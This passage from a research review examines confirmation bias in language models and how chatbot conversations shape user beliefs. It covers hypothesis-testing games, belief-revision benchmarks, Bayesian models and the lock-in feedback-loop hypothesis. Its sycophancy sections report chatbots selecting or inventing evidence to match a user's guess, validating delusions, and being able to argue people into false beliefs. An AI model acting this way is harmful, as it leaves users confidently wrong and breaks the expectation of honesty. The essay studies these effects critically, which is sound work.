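In the experiments so far, researchers chose the evidence and gave it to the model. A model that works as an agent, for example by looking for a software bug or running a series of experiments, has to choose its own evidence. If it chooses badly, it can search for a long time without finding out that its guess is wrong.

### Guessing a hidden rule

Jhaveri and colleagues adapted Wason's number task for models. Each game starts with three numbers that fit a hidden rule, such as "all prime" or "all positive". The model guesses the rule, proposes a new triple, is told whether that triple fits the hidden rule, and guesses again, for up to 45 turns. It gets no feedback on its guesses, and the game counts as a success if any of them is right. The study's eleven entries cover eight models, because three played both with and without extended reasoning,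 the long working-out that some models write before answering.

With plain instructions, success rates over 80 games ranged from 6% for the small Qwen3-8B without extended reasoning to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models tested fewer triples that broke their current guess than triples that fit it, with ratios between 0.14 and 0.72. Across models and prompts, higher ratios correlated with more success.

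An example game in the paper shows how a model can keep a wrong guess. The starting triple is 12, −36, −36, and the hidden rule is that all three numbers are even. The model guesses that the last two numbers are equal. It tries 2, 4, 4 and then 4, 6, 6, gets a "yes" both times, and keeps its guess. The table compares these two tests with two others the model could have tried.

| Triple | Fits the guess (last two equal) | Fits the hidden rule (all even) | Effect on the guess |
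|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 4 | Yes | Yes | None |
| 4, 6, 6 | Yes | Yes | None |
| 2, 4, 6 | No | Yes | Refutes it |
| 3, 5, 5 | Yes | No | Refutes it |

The first two triples fit both rules, so the likelihood ratio between the rules is 1 and the answers don't help the model tell which is right. Either of the other two triples would have shown that the guess was wrong. The triple 3, 5, 5 does so even though it fits the guess, because the guess and the true rule overlap only partly, which is one of the cases Klayman and Ha described. If the model had picked triples with equal last numbers at random, about three in four would have got a "no". It missed the mistake because it kept using even numbers, like those in the starting triple. The ratio of confirming to disconfirming tests can't show this, because it counts 3, 5, 5 as a confirming test, just like 4, 6, 6.

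### Biased testing or weak search

Extended reasoning made models more successful, even though they less often tested triples that did not fit their guesses. Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 33% to 41%, while the share of its triples that did not fit its guess fell from 33% to 12%. The two smaller Qwen3 models showed the same pattern. The improvement must have come from something else, such as better guesses or a better choice among the triples that fitted them.

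Some failures look more like weak search than bias. GPT-4o solved nine of its 80 games, all with its first guess, before it had tested anything. Its tests never led it to a rule it hadn't already thought of.

In another version of the game, Jhaveri and colleagues gave three Qwen3 models a list of the 12 possible rules for each starting triple and told them all were equally likely. The models had only four tests and five guesses. Even so, Qwen3-8B with extended reasoning found the rule in 69% of games, compared with 21% in the main version. Guessing five different rules at random from the list would succeed 42% of the time, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. But the difference suggests that much of the difficulty in the main version was thinking of the right rule.

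The ratio still correlated with success in this version, which is some evidence that it measures something useful. However, a prompt that raised Qwen3-14B's ratio from 0.87 to 1.91 did not change its success rate, which stayed at 79%.

### Prompting and training for better tests

That prompt, which Jhaveri and colleagues took from research on people, instructs the model to pick a feature of the example and try a triple with the opposite feature. A second prompt uses Tweney's DAX and MED labels and instructs the model to find two rules, one for the triples that fit and one for those that don't.

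On average, the two prompts raised success from 42% to 56% in the six set-ups with extended reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 78% with either prompt, the highest score in the main version of the game. In the five set-ups without extended reasoning, the opposites prompt raised average success from 19% to 25%, but the two-goal prompt lowered it to 13%.

With extended reasoning, most of the gain from the two-goal prompt came from three rules about signs, such as "all positive". Average success on these rose from 14% to 72%, while success on rules about number properties, such as "all cubes", fell from 65% to 57%. This roughly fits Klayman and Ha's analysis, because "all positive" is broad enough to contain wrong guesses such as "all prime", while "all cubes" is too narrow to contain most wrong guesses. The rules also differ in how readily a model proposes them, so breadth may not fully explain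 the difference.

Jhaveri and colleagues then recorded the tests that a model proposed under the opposites prompt, and trained a model to propose the same tests without the prompt. Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 41% to 64%. Qwen3-8B's rose from 21% to 35% when it was trained on its own tests, an increase just short of statistical significance, and to 59% when it was trained on the larger model's tests.

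Qwen3-8B also improved to 44% by learning from the larger model's ordinary tests, although its ratio hardly changed. So part of what it learned from the larger model was probably general skill at the game.

The trained models then played a different game, which involved finding out which objects switch on a machine. Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 57% to 77%, but Qwen3-8B showed no clear improvement. On hard mathematics problems, the researchers told each model when its answer was wrong and let it retry up to five times. Training on the number game raised Qwen3-8B's final score from 33% to 60% on one set of problems and from 30% to 40% on another. This suggests that the model became more likely to try a new approach, but not that it became better at detecting its own mistakes, because the researchers pointed them out.

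### Revising a conclusion after contrary evidence

Finding contrary evidence helps only if the model then revises its answer. *DERELAB* tests this with invented words, so that models can't rely on facts from their training data. A conversation might state that tools are generally made of titanium and that a Zibber is a tool. The model should then answer "yes" when asked whether the Zibber is made of titanium. If the conversation then adds that the Zibber is an exception, the model should switch to "no". Software works out the correct answer after each new fact.

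The main measure covers cases in which the model has just answered "yes". It compares the model's accuracy after a fact that supports the conclusion with its accuracy after a fact that defeats it. The table gives results for problems built on chains of general rules with exceptions and for problems built on hierarchies of categories.

| Model | Rules: supporting fact | Rules: defeating fact | Categories: defeating fact |
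|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.0% | 3.5% | 71.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 87.1% | 20.3% | 99.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.6% | 30.7% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, extended reasoning | 88.1% | 87.3% | 90.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 99.4% | 90.7% | 68.6% |

The gaps are large, but they don't all show that models protect their beliefs. A model that ignored every new fact and always answered "yes" would score 100% after supporting facts and 0% after defeating ones. Ruling out a simple preference for "yes" also requires knowing how models respond to supporting evidence after they have answered "no", but *DERELAB* leaves those cases out of its comparison.

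The instructions may also have affected the results. They explain when to answer "no" and when to answer "unknown" for categories but not for rules, which could help explain why GPT-5-mini did so badly on rules and almost perfectly on categories. They also required one-word answers, so models without extended reasoning had no room to work through a long chain.

Better evidence that some models get stuck comes from stretches of conversation in which the correct answer changed between the beginning and the end. On the rule problems, GPT-5.1 ended 43% of these stretches with its original answer, and Qwen3-32B did so in 48%. With extended reasoning, Qwen3-32B's figure fell to 3%. In the number game, extended reasoning had made the same model less likely to look for contrary evidence, so extended reasoning seems to help more with using such evidence than with finding it.

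*DERELAB* also asks models whether each new fact in the rule problems strengthens or weakens the conclusion. GPT-5-mini correctly labelled 95% of the defeating facts as weakening, but judged the conclusion itself correctly only 20% of the time. Llama-3.1-70B's figures were 85% and 15%. The paper describes this as knowing the answer without giving it.

That description may be too strong for GPT-5-mini, which kept its original answer to the end in only 2% of the stretches where it should have changed. Many of its errors were therefore probably "unknown" rather than "yes", and answering "unknown" is consistent with calling a fact weakening.

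The order of the questions affected the labels too. The conclusion question normally came first. When the researchers reversed the order for six models, Gemma-4-31B's accuracy at labelling defeating facts fell from 97% to 26%, and Qwen3-32B's fell from 80% to 41%. These models seem to have based the label partly on the answer they had just given. GPT-5-mini and Llama-3.1-70B were not among the six.

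Reversing the order did not remove the main effect. The gap between supporting and defeating facts stayed about the same for Gemma-4-31B and grew for the other five models. One version of Gemma 4 showed no gap in the usual order but a 26-point gap in the reversed order. GPT-5.1 and Gemma 4 are the newest models in any of these experiments, so the results may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

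### Predicting later opinions from earlier ones

For most real questions, no software can work out the right answer at each step. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) uses a test that doesn't need such software. Under Bayes' rule, a reasoner who hasn't yet seen new evidence should expect their opinion to stay the same on average, because if they expect the evidence to make them more confident, they should already be more confident.

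Suppose someone gives a claim a 60% chance of being true and is about to see the result of a test that comes back positive 75% of the time if the claim is true and 25% if it is false. A positive result, which has a 55% chance, would raise their estimate to about 82%. A negative result would lower it to about 33%. The average of these two estimates, weighted by the probability of each result, is exactly 60%.

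Across many questions, the starting opinion should therefore not predict the direction of the change. He and colleagues fit a straight line to the changes:

$$b_2 - b_1 = M b_1 + c + \text{error}$$

Here $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the model's earlier and later opinions, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $c$ is a constant. The slope $M$ is the martingale score, which is zero for an ideal reasoner. When the score is positive, high opinions tend to rise relative to low ones. With a score of 0.1, an opinion that starts at 80% moves 5 points further up, on average, than one that starts at 30%.

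He and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, debates from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decisions about whether a conference should accept a paper. GPT-4o estimated the opinion expressed in each step of the models' written reasoning. Scores were positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. They averaged 0.04 for forecasts, 0.09 for papers and 0.10 for the Reddit debates. Telling models to think critically barely changed the overall average, perhaps because that advice is much vaguer than telling them to try an opposite triple.

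A model can get a positive score without being biased. Suppose its opinions on two questions are 80% and 20% throughout, but its first sentences are cautious and read as 75% and 25%. As its wording becomes more direct, the readings move to 80% and 20%. This gives a score of 0.2, higher than any that He and colleagues found for written reasoning, even though the model's opinions stayed the same. Random errors in reading the first opinion would lower the score and could hide real bias.

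The forecasting results are the best evidence that the drift does harm. Set-ups with scores further from zero made worse forecasts. Set-ups with scores near zero did slightly better than answering 50% to every question, while those with scores around 0.04 did worse. This would be surprising if the models were only becoming more direct about well-founded opinions. He and colleagues did not find the same link for paper decisions, though they point out that acceptance is a noisy measure of quality.

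### Debating with copies of itself

He and colleagues also challenged each model's first answer by having two copies of the model argue opposite sides. With debate, none of the 18 forecasting set-ups had a score significantly different from zero, but 11 of the 18 set-ups for paper decisions had a significantly positive score.

Kim and Torr tested debate on three small models, asking each question with neutral wording and with wording slanted each way. Four copies of a model answered, saw one another's answers over two rounds, and took a majority vote. On TruthfulQA, Mistral 7B answered 30% of questions correctly under all three wordings without debate, but only 12% with it. For Phi-3 Mini, the share fell from 21% to almost zero. Copies of one model share many of its errors, so their agreement adds little evidence. On neutrally worded yes/no questions from another test, however, debate raised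 both models' accuracy by 11 points.

Kim and Torr's alternative, MoLaCE, combines several altered versions of the model instead of several copies. It first records the model's internal activity on pairs of questions that differ only in their slant, and averages the differences to get a direction, $v$. It then makes seven versions of the model by adding $\alpha v$ to the activity in a middle layer, with $\alpha$ running from −3 to 3. The final probability of each next token $z$ is a weighted average:

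$$P(z) = \sum_{\alpha=-3}^{3} w_\alpha\, p_\alpha(z)$$

Here $p_\alpha(z)$ is the probability from one version, and the weight $w_\alpha$ depends on how closely the user's question matches the direction $v$. The weights greatly affect accuracy. In a test with Llama 3.1 8B, at least one version gave the right answer to about 70% of the questions, but no single version got more than 38% right. Giving every version the same weight often did worse than using just one.

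With MoLaCE, Mistral answered 59% of TruthfulQA questions correctly under all three wordings, up from 30%. Llama improved from 4% to 23%, but on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, its share fell from 59% to 50%. In these experiments, the slant came from the user's wording. A model that has gathered one-sided evidence may need a different remedy, because the evidence is slanted as well as the question.

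## How conversation with a chatbot changes a user's beliefs

When people use a chatbot to think through an idea, they usually supply the hypothesis and get the evidence from the model. Suppose a user suspects that coffee is making them ill and asks what harm caffeine does. The model lists some harms, and the user counts the list as new evidence and asks how to give up coffee. Every answer may be accurate, but nobody has looked for evidence that the coffee is harmless.

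### How often chatbots agree with their users

Researchers measure sycophancy in several ways, and the results aren't interchangeable. The simplest is to count how often a chatbot agrees with the user. In *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers*, Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues (2024) gave five chatbots 333 opinions adapted from tweets about subjects such as climate change and abortion. On average, the chatbots agreed about three times as often as they disagreed, with ratios from 1.6 to 6.2. But a chatbot that agrees that climate change is real may be following the evidence rather than the user. Adas and colleagues avoided this problem by using paired prompts.

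Researchers also measure sycophancy using questions with known answers. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites two such studies from 2025. One found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of medical and mathematical cases, but models gave up a correct answer for a wrong one in only 14.7%. The 58.2% also includes cases where a model dropped a wrong answer when the user objected, which is often the right thing to do. In the other study, a user simply stated a belief in a wrong answer, and models from seven families agreed 63.7% of the time on average.

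Chatbots endorse outlandish claims less often. In tests published by Heterodox Academy, a group that promotes open debate in universities, chatbots gave some validation to ideas such as mind control through 5G networks in 3% to 20% of replies, depending on the model.

Most of these figures come from models released in 2025 or earlier. Instructions also matter. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes a Georgia Tech simulation in which telling a model not to simply agree cut the number of replies that went along with delusions by 73.8%.

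### Why a perfect reasoner can still be misled

Preference training probably explains part of this agreeableness, but agreeableness affects users the same way whatever its cause. Batista and Griffiths show that a sycophantic chatbot can mislead even someone who follows Bayes' rule perfectly.

Let $p(h)$ be the probability that the user gives to each hypothesis $h$. The user tells the chatbot one hypothesis, $h^*$, chosen in proportion to these probabilities. An unbiased chatbot would reply with an example $d$ drawn from the real world. A sycophantic one draws it from $p(d \mid h^*)$, the examples one would expect to see if $h^*$ were true. The user doesn't know this and updates as usual:

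$$p(h \mid d) = \frac{p(d \mid h)\,p(h)}{\sum_{h'} p(d \mid h')\,p(h')}$$

To find the average result, one weights each updated belief by how often the chatbot gives that example, which is $\sum_{h^*} p(d \mid h^*)\,p(h^*)$. This is the same as the denominator, so the two cancel:

$$\sum_d p(h \mid d) \sum_{h^*} p(d \mid h^*)\,p(h^*) = \sum_d p(d \mid h)\,p(h) = p(h)$$

When a chatbot invents evidence to suit the possibility a user names, the user's confidence stays the same on average. Suppose a coin lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time, and a user thinks there is a 60% chance that it favours heads. The user names that possibility 60% of the time, and the chatbot invents a toss using the odds of whichever possibility the user names. The user will see heads 56% of the time, which raises their estimate to 86%, and tails 44% of the time, which lowers it to 27%. The average is still 60%.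 If the coin really favoured heads and the chatbot reported real tosses, the average would rise to 74% after one toss.

Individual users still become more confident. After many rounds, about 60% of them would be almost certain that the coin favours heads and 40% almost certain that it favours tails, regardless of which is true. These users would get a perfect martingale score, because their starting opinions don't predict which way they will move. Their only mistake is assuming that the examples come from the real world.

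### Misleading people with true facts

Real chatbots don't usually invent all their evidence. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) also simulates a chatbot that states only facts. In each round, the user voices an opinion in line with their current belief, and the chatbot shares one of two facts. Each fact has a 60% chance of supporting the truth. An impartial chatbot picks one at random, while a sycophantic one picks whichever supports the user's opinion.

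Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each setting and counted how many users became at least 99% sure of the false claim. Hardly any did with an impartial chatbot, but half did with one that always flattered the user and could make things up. Restricting the chatbot to facts reduced the problem without removing it.

Only 40% of the facts support the false claim, but a user who voices it will get a supporting fact whenever at least one of the two facts supports it, which happens 64% of the time. Once the user gives the truth less than about a 29% chance, a chatbot that always flatters will show them more facts against the truth than for it. Someone who starts undecided would reach that point after three misleading facts in a row.

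Simulated users were also misled much less often when they were warned that the chatbot might be sycophantic and judged from its replies how sycophantic it was. They could recognize a chatbot that flattered them constantly, but a moderately sycophantic one still misled them more often than an impartial one did. A chatbot that selected true facts misled these users more than one that invented facts, probably because selection is harder to notice than fabrication.

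These simulations don't show how often real people are affected. Chandra and colleagues cite almost 300 reported cases of people who became highly confident of outlandish beliefs after long conversations with chatbots. In two well-known cases, the users came to suspect that the chatbot was being sycophantic and carried on anyway. Case reports can't show how many of these people would have developed such beliefs without a chatbot.

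### A number game with an agreeable partner

Batista and Griffiths tested their argument on 557 people with another version of Wason's task, in which the hidden rule was that all three numbers are even. Participants saw 2, 4, 6, guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-5.1 then showed them another triple, and they guessed again. There were three rounds, so each person saw only two new triples, both chosen by GPT-5.1. The table shows how the results depended on the instructions GPT-5.1 was given.

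| What the chatbot showed | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Triples that broke the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Triples that fitted the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Whatever it chose by default | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The default chatbot had much the same effect as one instructed to confirm people's guesses. People who saw random triples found the rule five times as often as people who used the default chatbot. Confirming and disconfirming triples had clearly different effects on people's confidence, but the difference in how often people found the rule was not statistically significant.

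Random triples may have worked best because a single one can rule out several wrong guesses. The triple 2, 8, 14 refutes "going up in twos" but fits "even numbers going up", while 14, 2, 8 refutes both.

A fifth group used a chatbot instructed to make them feel intelligent and correct, but not told which triples to show. In this group, 11.8% found the rule, so praise alone did not seem to make people do worse than with the default chatbot.

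In the random group, 16.1% of people dropped out without giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those who saw confirming triples. Struggling participants may have been more likely to leave, which would inflate the random group's success rate. But that rate would still be about 25% if all the missing people were counted as failures, and the group's confidence would still have fallen by about 48 points on average if theirs were counted as unchanged.

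The experiment shows that selected examples can keep people from noticing a mistake, even when every example is genuine. It is weaker evidence about strongly held beliefs, because the game took about five minutes, nobody was attached to their guess, and the default chatbot raised confidence by only five points. It's also unclear whether the default chatbot was sycophantic. Batista and Griffiths suggest it may have treated each guess as a request for a matching example.

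Myra Cheng and colleagues studied personal conflicts in a paper published in *Science* in 2026. According to the radio station WUOT (2026), people who talked to an affirming AI became 25% more convinced that they were right than those who talked to a non-affirming one, and were 10% less willing to apologise, fix the situation or change their behaviour. The review *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* adds that users trusted and preferred the sycophantic models.

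### How the question slants the answer

The wording of a user's question can slant the conversation before the model has agreed with anything. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 people. In the first, people rated their beliefs on subjects such as caffeine and nuclear energy, then wrote a search term to learn more. Depending on the subject, 9% to 34% of the terms leaned one way, and they tended slightly towards what the person already believed (correlations of 0.13 to 0.24). Few people seem to do this deliberately. When participants picked a food whose health effects they were unsure about, only 8% said they had worded their search to confirm a belief.

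Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned people to read ChatGPT's answer to one of two oppositely worded queries, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad". On nuclear energy, crime and gas prices, the two groups' beliefs ended up about half a standard deviation apart, even though the answers acknowledged the other side.

The wording of people's searches explained only a small part of why their beliefs persisted. In a Google study on caffeine, some people used their own search terms and others used a balanced one. A one-point difference in belief before the search predicted a 0.64-point difference afterwards among people who used their own terms, and a 0.55-point difference among those who used the balanced term. Some of the remaining persistence is reasonable, since a page of search results is often a weak reason to change one's mind.

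In a small study of 130 people, final beliefs were tied to earlier ones at least as closely after a second search as after one. This fits the idea that people don't broaden their questions on their own, but it doesn't show that their questions become narrower. Before a search, asking people to imagine using the opposite search term roughly halved the effect of the term they actually used.

Leung and Urminsky also varied the answers, instructing one chatbot to cover several viewpoints and another to give the most relevant answer. People who used the first ended up with more positive views of how mental ability changes with age than people who used the second, and they rated the answers just as useful. The study measured whether beliefs changed, so its results don't establish that the beliefs became more accurate.

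### Learning a bias from a machine

AI can also shift people's judgement without responding to their views. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second each and asked whether the faces were more happy or more sad on average. Exactly half the sets were sadder, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition network trained on their answers classified 65% of new sets as sad.

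The network exaggerated the bias because the answers were inconsistent. When it couldn't predict an answer from the faces, choosing the more common answer made it slightly more accurate. Glickman and Sharot confirmed this by training it on other labels. The network's bias was 3% when the labels were accurate apart from a 3% bias, but it classified every set as sad when the labels were random with the same bias.

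A new group of 50 people then judged more faces and saw the network's answer after each of their own. The share of faces they called "sad" in their first answers rose from 50% in practice rounds to 61% by the end. No such bias developed when people saw other people's answers instead. What people were told about the source also mattered. The share reached only 55% when the researchers presented the network's answers as a person's, and also 55% when they presented people's answers as an AI's.

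The same process can improve judgement. In another task, people estimated what share of moving dots were heading to the right. After working with an accurate algorithm, their own average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. A biased algorithm made them more biased. The two algorithms influenced people equally, but people thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

Glickman and Sharot call this a feedback loop, but they ran it only once, without retraining the network on the second group's answers. The tasks also had little to do with conversation or with beliefs people care about.

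Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, tested something closer to ordinary chatbot use. They had 1,912 Americans read about a 1919 strike and a 1968 student protest, either in summaries based on Wikipedia or in factually accurate ones by GPT-4o, then asked their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate. On a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal), readers of GPT-4o's default summaries averaged 3.57 and readers of the Wikipedia-based summaries averaged 3.47.

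The effect is small, and it wasn't statistically significant among liberals, moderates or conservatives taken separately. The comparison also can't show which text was closer to neutral. But it suggests that a model's choice of emphasis can shift opinions slightly, even when its facts are right and nobody has asked it to persuade.

### When the chatbot argues back

Chatbots can also talk people out of false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. The researchers gave these descriptions to GPT-4 Turbo and instructed it to persuade each person that the theory was wrong. It answered their arguments over three rounds, which took about eight minutes. A control group talked to it about an unrelated topic.

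In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more on a 100-point scale than in the control group, and in the second by 12.3 points more. Follow-ups to the first experiment found no significant return towards the old belief after two months. The effect was smaller, but still present, among people who considered the theory highly important to their worldview.

In September 2026, Costello and colleagues corrected their data, which reduced the number of people in the main analyses from 2,190 to 2,044. The overall reduction in belief was still about 20% and still lasted two months.

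*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) distinguishes switching sides from becoming more or less sure. According to the original figures, 27% of the people who argued with GPT-4 Turbo in the first experiment ended up below the midpoint of the scale. Most therefore still leaned towards their theory, though often with less confidence.

Later work supports the finding that conversations with AI can reduce belief in conspiracy theories. *Just the facts* varied the conversations in eight ways with 1,297 people, and the effect persisted under most of the changes. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues also found the effect for antisemitic theories in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes an experiment in which the effect was the same whether or not people recognised that they were talking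 to an AI.

Other experiments have produced conflicting results on how people respond when an AI contradicts them. A 2026 study from Michigan found that people discount an AI that disagrees with them. But in the experiments in Tomaino's *From People to Prompts* (2026), an AI tried to change people's minds while either posing as a person or presenting itself as an AI. When people thought it was an AI, they argued back less, because they didn't expect to persuade it, and it persuaded them more. This difference shrank when the researchers told people that the AI could be persuaded.

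Both findings could be right if people discount disagreement from an AI but discount it even more from another person. In Glickman and Sharot's face experiment, people kept their own answer in 67% of cases when the AI disagreed and in 89% when another person did. The content of the disagreement probably matters too, since a detailed reply to someone's own evidence gives them more reason to change their mind than a bare contradiction does.

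The conspiracy studies and the work on sycophancy are easier to reconcile because the chatbots had different instructions. Costello and colleagues told theirs to argue against the user, which a default chatbot often won't do. A chatbot that can argue people out of a false belief could presumably also argue them into one.

People may also avoid chatbots that argue. Lee describes an experiment by Braden Hall and William Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot that agreed with them, one that challenged them or a default one. Those with the challenging chatbot wrote longer replies and felt they had learned more, but people enjoyed the agreeable one more and were more eager to use it again. The default chatbot had similar effects to the agreeable one.

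Relationship problems rarely have a right answer, so this experiment can't show which chatbot made people's beliefs more accurate. A better test would use the same three chatbots on factual questions, include both people who start out right and people who start out wrong, and check their beliefs again months later.

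## How shared reliance on one model can fix a false belief in a population

The experiments on conversation each followed one person and one chatbot. In practice, millions of people use the same few chatbots, and developers train new versions partly on what users write and prefer. A belief can therefore pass from users to a chatbot and back, and users may mistake the chatbot's agreement for independent support.

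*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) argues that this loop will eventually make a population settle on false beliefs that contrary evidence can hardly change. It supports this with a mathematical theory, a simulation and an analysis of real conversations.

### Counting the same evidence again

In the theory, $N-1$ users and one chatbot estimate an unknown quantity. In each round, every user measures it privately, with an independent error of variance $\sigma^2$. After $t$ rounds, user $i$ has a private average $m_{i,t}$. Its precision, which is one divided by its variance, is $p_t = t/\sigma^2$, proportional to the number of measurements.

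Users don't tell the chatbot their private averages. They tell it their overall beliefs, which already include what the chatbot told them earlier. Let $b_{i,t}$ be user $i$'s overall belief and $q_{i,t}$ the precision the user claims for it, and let $b_{c,t}$ and $q_{c,t}$ be the same for the chatbot. Each user averages the private evidence with the chatbot's last summary, weighted by precision:

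$$q_{i,t+1} = p_{t+1} + \lambda_2 q_{c,t}, \qquad b_{i,t+1} = \frac{p_{t+1}m_{i,t+1} + \lambda_2 q_{c,t}b_{c,t}}{q_{i,t+1}}$$

The chatbot pools the users' beliefs in the same way:

$$q_{c,t+1} = \lambda_1 \sum_i q_{i,t}, \qquad b_{c,t+1} = \frac{\lambda_1\sum_i q_{i,t}b_{i,t}}{q_{c,t+1}}$$

Here $\lambda_1$ is the chatbot's trust in each user and $\lambda_2$ is each user's trust in the chatbot. A trust of 1 means counting a claimed precision in full, and a trust of 0.1 means counting a tenth of it. Qiu and colleagues also let the chatbot make its own measurements, which doesn't affect the threshold derived below.

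These formulas would be correct if the sources were independent. Suppose there are two users, Ann and Ben, with full trust in both directions. Ann measures 14, Ben measures 10, and for now neither measures again. The table shows their beliefs, with the number of measurements attributed to each belief in brackets.

| | Ann | Ben | Chatbot's next summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| First measurements | 14 (1) | 10 (1) | 12 (2) |
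| After hearing one summary | 12.7 (3) | 11.3 (3) | 12 (6) |
| After hearing two summaries | 12.3 (7) | 11.7 (7) | 12 (14) |

The first summary is correct. Ann and Ben then each add it to their own measurement, which it already includes. The chatbot adds up their new claims as if they were separate. After two rounds, the summary counts 14 measurements when only two exist.

Suppose Ann and Ben each measure again and get 10. The average of all four measurements is 11, but Ann's belief becomes 12 and Ben's 11.75, because each of them counts the earlier summary as 14 measurements. The next summary is about 11.9 and counts as 32.

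### When the loop outgrows the evidence

Putting the chatbot's formula into the users' formula shows what happens to a user's claimed precision over one round trip:

$$q_{i,t+2} = p_{t+2} + (N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2\, q_{i,t}$$

The first term is real evidence, which grows by the same amount each round. The second is the user's old claim multiplied by $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$. If this factor is below 1, old claims fade and beliefs approach the truth, but if it is above 1, old claims grow exponentially and new measurements have less and less influence.

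With 100 users and trust of 0.1 each way, the product is exactly 1. The chatbot counts each of the 100 claims as a tenth of a claim, for a total of ten, and each user counts a tenth of that total, or one claim. Beliefs still approach the truth in this borderline case, but claimed precision grows with the square of the number of rounds, so users eventually become surer than their evidence justifies. With slightly more trust, the group has no chance of settling on the exact truth, according to the theorem.

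The theorem's wording in the main text is confusing because it uses the symbol for the private average. The theorem would be false of that average, since an average of independent, unbiased measurements always approaches the truth. The proof in the appendix deals with the overall belief instead. Users in a locked-in population therefore still have accurate private averages but give them almost no weight.

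The theorem also doesn't give the distance between the group's final belief and the truth. In the equations, the final belief is an average of all the users' measurements, with the early ones counting most. If the product is 1.1, measurements from each round trip count about 9% less than those from the previous one. With 100 users, this average is as accurate as a plain average of about 4,200 measurements. If a single measurement is typically off by 10 units, the group's final belief is off by about 0.15 units.

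In this theory, a "false" belief can be very close to the truth, because the users' errors are independent and mostly cancel out. The loop is much more dangerous if the early evidence contains a shared mistake, such as an error in a widely copied report. The group would then grow more certain of that mistake, and better evidence would arrive too late to change its belief.

### A hundred simulated agents

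Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 agents, each played by the small model GPT-4.1-Nano. The agents held one-sentence beliefs about topics from Reddit's r/ChangeMyView, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, they consulted an "authority" that had access to the group's beliefs and was played by the same model, then updated their own beliefs. GPT-4.1 placed each belief on a scale from 0 to 1, with an extreme position at each end.

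The agents' beliefs converged on all four topics, ending near 0.1 or 0.9. On whether US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring, their beliefs started on both sides and averaged about 0.5. After 200 rounds, almost all were near 0.9.

The prompts pushed the agents in this direction by describing the authority as an expert, telling it to choose one of the existing beliefs, and telling the agents to take an unambiguous stance. Copying can also eliminate views by chance, since a statement that nobody picks in one round may never come back. The agents received no new evidence, so the simulation couldn't distinguish lock-in, where a belief persists despite contrary evidence, from ordinary agreement.

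An earlier design shows how much such details matter. One hundred simulated users consulted a tutor and edited a shared list of 100 statements, with the lowest-ranked ones dropping off. In two of three runs, one topic took over the list. It was research integrity in one run and the thalamus, a part of the brain, in the other. When the researchers removed the limit on the list's length, the effect disappeared. They concluded that the limit had probably caused it and abandoned the design.

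Language models are also doubtful stand-ins for people. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) found that models conformed to social influence more than people did in 11 of 12 comparisons. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) found that groups of models agreed more than the human groups they imitated, and that their near-total agreement was mostly on wrong answers. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with 391 people who read Reddit comments. The models changed their positions more often than people did, but by less each time.

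Adding people to a group of AIs seems to help preserve variety. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants revised one another's stories. AI-only groups lost variety, while mixed groups of people and AI kept a better balance between creativity and variety. A real population would therefore probably converge more slowly than the one in the simulation by Qiu and colleagues.

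### Looking for the loop in real conversations

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real use in WildChat, a set of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a separate website over about a year. They removed 97,809 conversations that looked automated and used a language model to list the concepts in each remaining conversation. They then used clustering software to arrange about 5.4 million concepts in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. The main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion.

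Their main measure of diversity compares pairs of concepts $u$ and $v$ picked at random from users' messages:

$$D = 1 - \frac{\log \operatorname{E}\bigl[\,|T|/|T_{uv}|\,\bigr]}{\log |T|}$$

Here $|T|$ is the size of the whole tree, $|T_{uv}|$ is the size of the smallest branch containing both concepts, and $\operatorname{E}$ is the average over pairs. The measure is 1 if the concepts are unrelated and 0 if they are all identical. In a tree of this size, a score of 0.5 would mean that everything people discussed fit on a branch holding about one in 2,300 of the tree's concepts.

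If people's ideas were narrowing, diversity should have fallen over time. Diversity fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. When the analysis included all concepts, diversity fell in both groups.

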